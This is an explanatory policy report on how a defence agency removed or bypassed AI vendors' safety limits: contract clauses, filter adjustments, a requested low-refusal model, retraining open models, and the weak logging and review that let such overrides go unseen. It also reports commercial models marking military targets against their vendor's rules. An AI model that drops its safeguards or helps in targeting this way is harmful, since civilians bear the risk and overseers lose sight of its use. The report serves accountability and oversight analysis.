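# Transparency and recourse when a defence agency overrides a vendor's safety restrictions on an AI system

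## Vendor safety limits and how a defence agency gets them removed

Companies that develop large AI models set limits on what customers may do with them. Some limits are built into the software, so that the model refuses a request or a filter blocks it. Others exist only in the terms that the customer accepts. Defence agencies buy these models for work such as intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and the limits may forbid some of the uses an agency wants. An override is any step by which the agency removes or avoids one of these limits, whether or not the developer has agreed to it or even knows about it.

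Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, over two limits that Anthropic refused to drop. The lawsuits that followed made public a good deal of information about how such limits work, including some evidence of how little they do.

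### Three layers of limits

Judge Rita Lin gave the fullest description of a vendor's safety limits in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably (known as alignment), so the model itself may decline a request. Second, Anthropic runs safeguards around the model that detect activity the company considers harmful in real time and can sometimes intervene. Third, its usage policy sets contract terms under which users agree not to use Claude for applications it was not developed for or is not ready for.

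Training and real-time filters are technical safeguards that act on a request regardless of what the user has signed. A usage policy works only if the user follows it or someone notices a violation.

A vendor's usage rules, model behaviour and filters can also be inconsistent with one another. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* described a November 2026 test by the evaluation firm Vals AI in which two of Anthropic's leading commercial models marked military targets in more than 70 per cent of responses to plain requests, and no filter intervened. Anthropic's own rules bar the use of Claude to build targeting software.

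Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner platforms. These models have weaker protections. According to the district court, a monitoring safeguard records a risk score for prompts (the instructions users type), but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block requests or change what the model does. The usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It has always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit": Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model.

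It is harder to tell how much the trained layer restricts Claude Gov. Once Anthropic has handed over a model, it cannot alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. New behaviour requires a newly trained model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court gave weight to training. The majority pointed to Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", as ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's account and the court's are compatible, because a model can refuse some tasks as a result of its training while the two prohibitions that caused the dispute depend on a signed agreement. An agency does not need to change the software to override a signed agreement.

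### The dispute of 2025–26

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's in-house AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. One covered lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. The other covered mass surveillance of Americans, where it thought AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft language. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, writing that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable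 enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company and announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The written designation is dated 3 March, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In August Judge Lin set aside a designation made under one statute, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under another.

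So the department excluded Anthropic for refusing. It did not remove the two limits, which stayed in the usage policy for defence work from first to last. (Lin later found that the company's public criticism was a substantial motive for the punishment, which complicates the reason for the exclusion but not the fate of the limits.)

The two sides disagreed less about the dangers than about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other vendors who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over it. On that view, the law already limits military conduct, and a supplier should not add limits of its own. Anthropic answered in March that its two exceptions covered "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. The central question is whether a ban on a whole category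 of use amounts to a veto over operations, which depends a lot on how often real operations would fall into that category. Anthropic wrote in February that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not held up the armed forces' use of its models.

### Routes to an override

An agency can change the contract, get the vendor to alter its technical safeguards, ignore the terms, use legal force, or buy from another vendor. The evidence is much stronger for some of these options than for others.

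The best documented way for a defence agency to remove a vendor's limits is to change the contract. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days (by 8 July) to every contract through which it buys AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, so it removes any usage restriction stricter than the law.

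The memorandum is an instruction, so it doesn't prove that every later contract has the clause, but there is evidence that some do. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a term allowing "all lawful purposes", next to stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

A vendor can also agree to an exception for a single case. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, while Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Under this arrangement, the vendor would have known of each override before it happened, which none of the other arrangements on record guarantees, though a commander would understandably dislike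 having to call.

A new contract term does not change the technical safeguards, so a model may still refuse a lawful request, and the agency then needs the vendor's help. In one documented civilian case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the district court, when Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A continuing example from defence is Claude Gov's monitor, which can observe but not intervene.

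The Google case is less certain. In April 2026 Google signed an agreement for classified use of its Gemini models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the "all lawful use" term through its own source, but relied on The Information for the claim that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the same account, also mentioned filters. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* noted that the full contract is classified. None of these reports shows that the government has asked for a change yet.

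OpenAI publicly took the opposite position. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections it runs around the model, and that it will not give the department a version with the guardrails off. It also says other laboratories have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI is a competitor and made this claim in a post defending its own deal, but the claim is fairly consistent with what Lin wrote about Claude Gov.

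There is no documented case of a defence agency using an AI system in breach of the vendor's terms. The closest is Michael's complaint, in the memorandum that justified the designation, that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later traced this to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. But Michael described the use as clearly permitted under the existing terms, and Amodei told the department before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection to it.

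The lack of a known breach is weak evidence that none has happened, because the party with the most reason to complain cannot read the prompts or see the risk scores. OpenAI says it is better placed to detect a breach because its models run only in the cloud, where it can operate and update classifiers (programs that flag risky requests) and check for itself whether the department keeps to the limits. It also says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

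The government has threatened legal compulsion but, as far as Lin's account shows, has not used it. At the meeting on 24 February Hegseth warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the alternative Hegseth threatened in the same meeting, since invoking the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security and the alternative would have treated it as a danger. On 27 February Trump threatened, more vaguely, "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

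The department turned to other vendors instead. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. On 1 May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Switching vendors does not override Anthropic's limits, which still apply to Anthropic's models, but the effect on what the military can do with AI may be the same as if the department had overridden them.

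Whether the department got what it wanted by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI depends on the wording of the contracts. OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It restated all three in July, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department got what it wanted if those limits only restate existing law, but if they go further, it gained much less from the switch than Hegseth had demanded of Anthropic.

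The exclusion probably also made it easier to get other vendors to remove their limits by contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared similar treatment. A vendor that later agrees to an "any lawful use" clause does so knowing that refusal could bring similar losses.

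### Who finds out, and who can obtain a remedy

Who knows that a safety limit no longer applies depends on how the agency got around it. When a vendor agrees by contract to remove a limit, the vendor knows, but the public may depend on a leak to find out, as it did with Google's filters. When an agency breaks the terms on a system the vendor cannot monitor, perhaps only the agency knows. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), dated 2 July, the Office of Senator Warren raised the question of whether the department tells Congress and the public at all how it uses these tools.

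Knowing about an override does not by itself give anyone a way to act on it. A vendor has little to complain of if it agreed to drop the limit, and if the agency secretly broke its terms, it might have a good claim without knowing it. Anthropic got into court quickly because the government had announced the company's exclusion on social media. Its suit was over that exclusion, so the case did not test what a vendor can do when an agency keeps the model and disregards the limit. A person harmed by a military use of AI is worse placed than any vendor, because they were never a party to the contract and may not learn that a model was involved, let alone that its developer had once prohibited the use.

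## Contract terms and who can see how the model is used

What a vendor can learn about an override depends largely on its contract, and the Defense Department has been trying to standardize those contracts since January 2026. In a passage on "responsible AI" in the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and ordered that contracts include "any lawful use" language. He asked the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for standard wording, so contracting officers presumably now start from that clause, and a vendor that wants narrower terms has to argue for an exception. The clause does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice the department decides, on the advice of its own lawyers, unless an outsider learns of the use and can challenge it in court.

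Other parts of the memorandum affect safety limits less directly. Hegseth told the department to get the latest models to its users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Because a model's refusals come partly from its training, each replacement may refuse different things, and 30 days leaves little time to test for changes. He also listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who relaxed a safeguard under these orders could fairly claim to be following policy.

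In June President Trump set a similar policy for all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Although a vendor needs approval before it materially changes a model, the government has no matching duty to tell the vendor when it has changed or switched off one of the vendor's safeguards.

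### The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google terms

The evidence for the three sets of terms varies in quality. Largely undisputed findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cover Anthropic's terms. OpenAI published excerpts of its contract, and the government later released a redacted copy to reporters who had sued for it, as described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Almost everything public about Google's agreement comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quoted the key passages from that account.

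| Term | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | National security uses outside the prohibited categories | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | No domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
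| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule requires human control | No autonomous weapons or target selection without appropriate human oversight |
| Say over operations | None, apart from the two prohibitions | None stated, but OpenAI says it can end the contract for breach | No right to control or veto lawful decisions |
| Control of safeguards | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter it after delivery | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Google adjusts filters at the government's request |
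| Basis | Court findings | OpenAI's excerpts and a redacted government copy | One anonymous source, except the general permission |

Google's limits look the weakest as written. The parties reportedly agreed that its system "should not be used for" the listed purposes, which is softer than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause. The phrase about human oversight also seems to qualify both prohibitions, so Google's terms, read literally, would allow mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human supervision.

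The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described The Information's source only as a person familiar with the matter, while Engadget described the source as someone inside Google. One named person, Google DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, has backed the source's account of the veto and the filters. He posted that Google "can't veto usage" and "commits to modify safety filters at government request" (Fortune, 2026). Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, so he may have known the terms first-hand, but he may also have been repeating the published story. The contract probably includes the filter term, but no public document confirms it.

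OpenAI's contract is narrower than its public promises in at least one respect. Its stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the contract text OpenAI published, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing, and there may well be no such rule. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgment and does not require a person to approve each use of force.

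OpenAI says that running its models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. The Decoder disputed this, arguing that a drone could take its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server with no person involved.

The company also says its contract holds the department to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later loosens them. The published excerpts support this only in part. They cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to whatever law and policy require, without giving a date. This matters in practice because NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to update the directive.

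OpenAI got firmer language on surveillance after a public backlash. An addition it announced on 2 March covers personal data that the government buys commercially, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not formally signed it. The clause bars "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it does not cover a danger Anthropic had raised in its own talks, that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

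The most important claim here is that OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the contract language the company published has no clause granting it. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific wording in March, a spokesperson sent links to earlier statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The copy released in September has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google or xAI documents, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the absence means little so far.

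Full discretion for OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with NSPM-11. If OpenAI updates a filter on its own judgment and the filter then blocks a military user, a company has prevented the use of a system the military depends on. Perhaps the department reads the policy narrowly, or the two sides have since changed the terms. OpenAI's discretion may also have always been less complete than OpenAI has publicly suggested.

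### How much a vendor can see

Anthropic is further removed from the military user than it would be in a direct sale. It had a prototype agreement with the department itself from July 2025, but the department used Claude Gov through other companies. Anthropic named Palantir, a data-analysis contractor that had built Claude into work on classified networks, as one of them. According to the district court, those partners agreed to the usage policy for defence work, and Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it supplied the model. Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores, and it does not run or supervise the tests that each new model must pass, but only responds to the department's feedback.

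To find out how the military uses its model, a company in that position has to ask. The executive's remark to a software vendor, which Michael complained about, may have been such a question. Lin found nothing in the administrative record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the task's legality or morality, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop it. Neither named the operation. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and in the Iran conflict, but nothing in the court's account links the remark to either.

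Whatever the executive meant by the remark, Michael used it against Anthropic, which has shown other vendors that asking how the military uses their product can count against them. That probably matters more in practice than any contract clause, because asking is the easiest way for a company with no access to logs to find out.

Later events suggest that Anthropic did not become better informed. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. The Wall Street Journal had reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in Iran for tasks including identifying targets. The six-month phase-out was still running, so this use did not in itself defy Hegseth's order. Identifying targets breaks Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous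 warfare only if no person makes the decision to strike. To check whether a person did, Anthropic would need to know what happened after Claude produced its answer, which even a full set of prompts might not reveal.

OpenAI should be able to see more if its deployment works as the company describes. It runs the filters itself, and its contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands. But people with security clearances generally cannot share classified information with colleagues who lack them. An engineer at a command might recognise a forbidden use but be unable to tell the OpenAI executives who could end the contract. The "System Oversight" section may deal with this.

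Open models are at the other extreme, because the customer can inspect and modify their internal workings. The classified-network agreements of May 2026 included Nvidia, which offers open models called Nemotron, and Reflection AI, a start-up developing its own. TechSpot noted that the military can tailor such models to its purposes. It could also retrain one to refuse less, without the developer's permission or knowledge.

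### When the record of a change is unclear

Even when both sides know of a proposal to loosen a safeguard, it can be hard to establish later what they agreed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described contract amendment P00003, under which OpenAI would supply "Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The reporters had asked the government only for signed contracts, and nothing in the released file marked the amendment as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI accepted some version of the amendment.

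OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first told the reporters that the document was the signed version, withdrew this within hours, and days later said it was not the final text. A Defense Department spokesman then said no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The later agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted its contents.

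OpenAI's denial is specific and the department supports it, so officials most likely released the wrong draft. But OpenAI acknowledges that the department asked for a model that seldom refuses, and for several days the government's lawyer could not say with confidence which text was in force. An auditor who later wanted to know whether a safeguard had been removed with permission would have the same difficulty.

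### The argument over a vendor veto

The department's case starts from accountability. In NSPM-11, Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use within the law. Elected leaders and military commanders answer for the use of force, while a software company answers mainly to its owners. Some critics of military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that she found it worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are properly the duty of states.

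I think this is the department's better argument, but it depends on someone being able to check whether the law actually limits what the military does. When the use is secret, the officials who judge whether it is lawful may belong to the organisation that wants it. A contractual limit at least gives someone outside the chain of command a reason to check how the system is used.

The department also argued that a supplier's veto puts operations at risk, but its evidence for this was thin. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic showed that it could do neither. Lin found that the government then dropped this claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it. But the department tests each version and decides when to deploy it. The usage restrictions had also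 been in force for two years. During that time, Anthropic gained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and received only praise for Claude's performance from its government customers.

Some of the operational concern is still valid, because a commander could lose time that matters while calling a company for an exception or working around a trained refusal. A vendor's sudden withdrawal would also disrupt operations, though Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier.

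The department's agreement with OpenAI makes its objection to Anthropic harder to understand. If OpenAI's account of its cloud service is right, OpenAI has far more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had over a model it could not access. Either the department was willing to give a vendor that power as long as the contract said "all lawful purposes", or the redacted terms remove much of the control OpenAI says it kept.

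Anthropic argued against lethal autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the department in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how these models behave, including their "edge cases" and "failure modes", and did not second-guess its military expertise. The department had already conceded that vendors know things about their models that it does not, because its 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all called for "risk forecasting" from the companies to help it avoid surprises from new models. But Khlaaf told The Intercept that the forecasts so far had contained little evidence and tended to favour the companies' own interests, and she would rather rely on independent assessment.

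Still, knowing more about a danger gives a vendor a stronger reason to warn a customer than to forbid the use, because the customer can choose to accept a risk it understands. But much of the risk from weapons falls on people who have not accepted it, such as civilians near a target, and this gives a vendor some ground for refusing outright. A refusal based on reliability should not be permanent, however. Amodei has said that he does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, so the limit should be lifted if the system passes a test run by someone other than the seller, but none of the published terms includes such a test.

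A more reliable model makes mass surveillance easier. Amodei gave the example of the government buying commercial datasets on Americans and analysing them with AI. "That actually isn't illegal," he told CBS. "It was just never useful before the era of AI." Fortune (2026) reported that some legal and policy experts also saw a possible gap in the law. According to OpenAI, the department replied that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it.

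The department's conduct supports Amodei to some extent. Within days of signing with OpenAI, it agreed to a clause that names commercially acquired data, which would have been unnecessary if everyone already read the law as forbidding the practice. Lawyers do add such clauses "for the avoidance of doubt", and this one uses those words, but its inclusion suggests that the law was not entirely clear. Closing a gap in surveillance law is ultimately Congress's job, and a vendor's contract is a poor substitute because it binds one supplier's product and lasts only until the next negotiation. Until Congress acts, though, removing the vendor's limit leaves no limit on uses that fall into the gap.

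### Terms that would make an override visible

A vendor could give up any say over operations and still insist on being told when its safeguards are removed. The department could agree to this without giving the vendor a place in the chain of command. Four contract terms would achieve most of this, but none appears in the published parts of the three agreements.

An official would make a written record each time anyone loosens a usage limit, adjusts a filter or installs a model trained to refuse less. The record would state what changed, in which version, who asked for it, who approved it, for what kind of use and until when. With such a record, the government's lawyer could have settled the question about OpenAI's amendment in minutes. NSPM-11 already has a similar procedure for a different purpose. An agency head who needs to keep working with a company that breaks the policy may grant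 an exception of up to a year, and must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

Under a notice requirement, the department would tell named, cleared staff at the vendor about each change within a fixed number of days after making it. Commanders would not have to wait for an answer, which is the objection to calling the vendor in real time. The notice would need to give only the category of use, without identifying the operation. Where a vendor sells through a partner, as Anthropic did, the partner's contract must require it to pass the notice on. This requirement would not expose an agency that is deliberately breaking the terms, because the agency will not report itself.

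**Retained logs.** Detecting a breach depends on logs. Claude Gov's monitor already records a risk score for each prompt, but a score alone reveals little. An investigator would also need the prompt, the model's answer, the model version and the state of the filters at the time. These records would have to be kept long enough for a complaint or inquiry to begin. They would also be valuable to foreign spies, which is a good reason to keep them on the department's own classified systems, under the control of someone outside the unit that uses the model.

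OpenAI says it can verify that the department respects its red lines, but it has a contract worth up to $200 million to protect and has seen the government punish a competitor. The department also has reasons not to investigate closely. A cleared examiner who works for neither could compare the logs with the change record. A log entry showing that a filter was switched off on a date with no recorded change would suggest an unrecorded override. If the department runs and modifies an open model itself, the developer holds no logs and may have no continuing role, so the logging duty would have to bind the department directly, along with any cloud company that hosts the model.

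## Reviews, audits and inspections of the Defense Department's AI

The Defense Department employs people who review weapons, test software and audit programmes, and some of them can see records that no vendor can. One of them could in principle spot an override by comparing the vendor's original model with the one a military unit is running. But each check is triggered by a specific event, such as a new weapon, a new software version or a request from Congress. The rules for these checks don't list removing a vendor's limit as a trigger, so an override leads to a review only when it also changes something the reviewers already watch.

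### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The strictest check applies to autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. A second approval is required before fielding (putting it into operational use), with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

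At the development stage, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or seek the operator's input. The officials also check for testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the controls work and that lawyers have finished their review, and they must confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data, surroundings and use.

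The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from these requirements. It also exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. It does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons allows software to find, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. US Central Command's reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran would need no senior review if a person made that decision each time. A language model that only drafts a target list may not count as a weapon system at all. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data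 and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition in the rules.

If the department persuaded Anthropic to drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, the change to the contract would not trigger any review, audit or inspection. If the department then built Claude into a drone that chose and attacked people by itself, the drone would need senior review because it was a new autonomous weapon, whether or not Anthropic had ever objected.

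It is harder to tell whether a new review is needed when an already approved weapon loses a technical safeguard. One is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and take the weapon outside the earlier approval. Retraining a model to refuse less changes the algorithm, but somebody in the programme has to decide whether the change is substantial. A working group of officials can advise on that question if a military service asks. Its members must all be federal employees or serving military personnel, so a vendor that knew what the safeguard was for could not join.

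The directive provides for one record that an inspector would find useful. The acquisition under secretary must make sure that department guidance calls for a written determination whenever a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. The document would show that someone had considered whether the weapon was exempt and what they had decided. The directive does not require the department to publish it or send it to the vendor.

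It is unclear how often senior reviews happen. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through one (Human Rights Watch, 2023). At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual systems. The lack of required reviews by 2019 may mean that the department was not building the kind of weapons they cover, but it also means that the strictest check had no known track record when the current rules came in.

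### The waiver and the order to rewrite the directive

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive those reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the section listing what the officials must verify, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. A weapon fielded under a waiver should therefore still have test results and a legal opinion on file, but the senior officials need not have read them before the weapon went into use. The department must notify Congress of a waiver.

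A waiver also has no effect on a vendor's contract. The deputy secretary could waive the senior review of a weapon that the vendor's terms still prohibit, and the directive does not require the official who requests the waiver or the one who grants it to check those terms.

Emil Michael negotiated with Anthropic as under secretary for research and engineering. Whoever holds that post also helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development, and can request a waiver. The same official can therefore press a vendor to drop a limit on autonomous weapons and then help decide whether to approve the weapon that follows, though two other officials would have to agree.

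NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have announced a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the revision without publicity, as it recently did with another document. In April the department approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not disclose it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine is unclassified, but the only version available to the public dates from 2018.

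The White House described the new directive only in general terms. The directive must promote "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and must fit the memorandum's wider policy, and the department must review it every year. The wider policy calls for reliable and controllable AI, but it also calls for faster adoption and forbids vendors from having the power to block a system. A drafter could use it to justify either tighter or looser reviews. The memorandum also set the same 90-day deadline for a classified annex and for a governance policy, with reporting requirements, covering AI in national security systems. The annex could contain some of the rules that matter most for an override, and a vendor without cleared staff could not read them.

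The directive's wording matters more with the new targeting doctrine, which describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the present directive, a weapon of the second kind that fired unless somebody stopped it would count as autonomous, and it would need senior review if it were built to attack people. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If so, few of today's systems would need senior review, and the number in the next generation that need it will depend on the revised directive.

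Congress may settle some of this. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, compared the House and Senate drafts of the next defence policy law as they stood in July. The House draft would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The Senate draft would set much more detailed rules but did not directly address the waiver, so it was unclear whether the waiver would survive.

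### Testing and legal review

The directive's testing rules apply more widely than the senior review because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere. Changes made after the first round of operational testing must be tested too, "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". If a vendor's filter was part of the weapon's software, switching it off should trigger such a test and leave a report in the programme's files.

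Whether testers would report a missing safeguard depends on what the Defense Department regards as a critical safety feature. A block on firing outside a set area would surely qualify, but a tester might see a trained reluctance to help plan strikes as a defect. In NSPM-11 Trump defined reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. Under those definitions, a model that refuses a lawful request could score worse than the same model with its refusals trained out. The memorandum also told the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, or by early October. Those methods could settle whether testers treat a missing safeguard as a problem or an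 improvement.

Other changes affect who tests systems and how quickly. Kraus (2026) noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that section 218 of the FY2026 NDAA creates an alternative test pathway for all new software programmes, meant to "enhance agility". On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, a plan for a new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Having the same people test and deploy a system should shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it also gives the testers a stake in the system passing.

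Legal review starts when the department plans to acquire or modify a weapon. Military lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war, and the department's general counsel coordinates on systems that go to senior review. This process is poorly suited to detecting most overrides. The limits in dispute in 2026 were stricter than the law, at least by Anthropic's account, so a lawyer who asked only whether a use was legal would not object to removing them. The result could be different if the department removed a technical safeguard that the lawyers had relied on, such as a block on attacking protected sites, because that would modify the weapon and the earlier legal opinion would no longer describe it accurately.

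The lawyers may also have little time. For counter-drone weapons, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* described a memorandum of 28 September under which legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, which gives a doubtful reviewer some incentive to approve. The memorandum covers only counter-drone equipment, where delay can cost lives, and is not a rule for all weapons, but it does show what pace the department now considers reasonable.

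### Responsible AI outside weapons

Most military uses of AI are not weapons, and for these uses the department relies on policies it calls Responsible AI. The policies consist mainly of ethical principles from 2020, six tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan for carrying them out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined these policies in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February.

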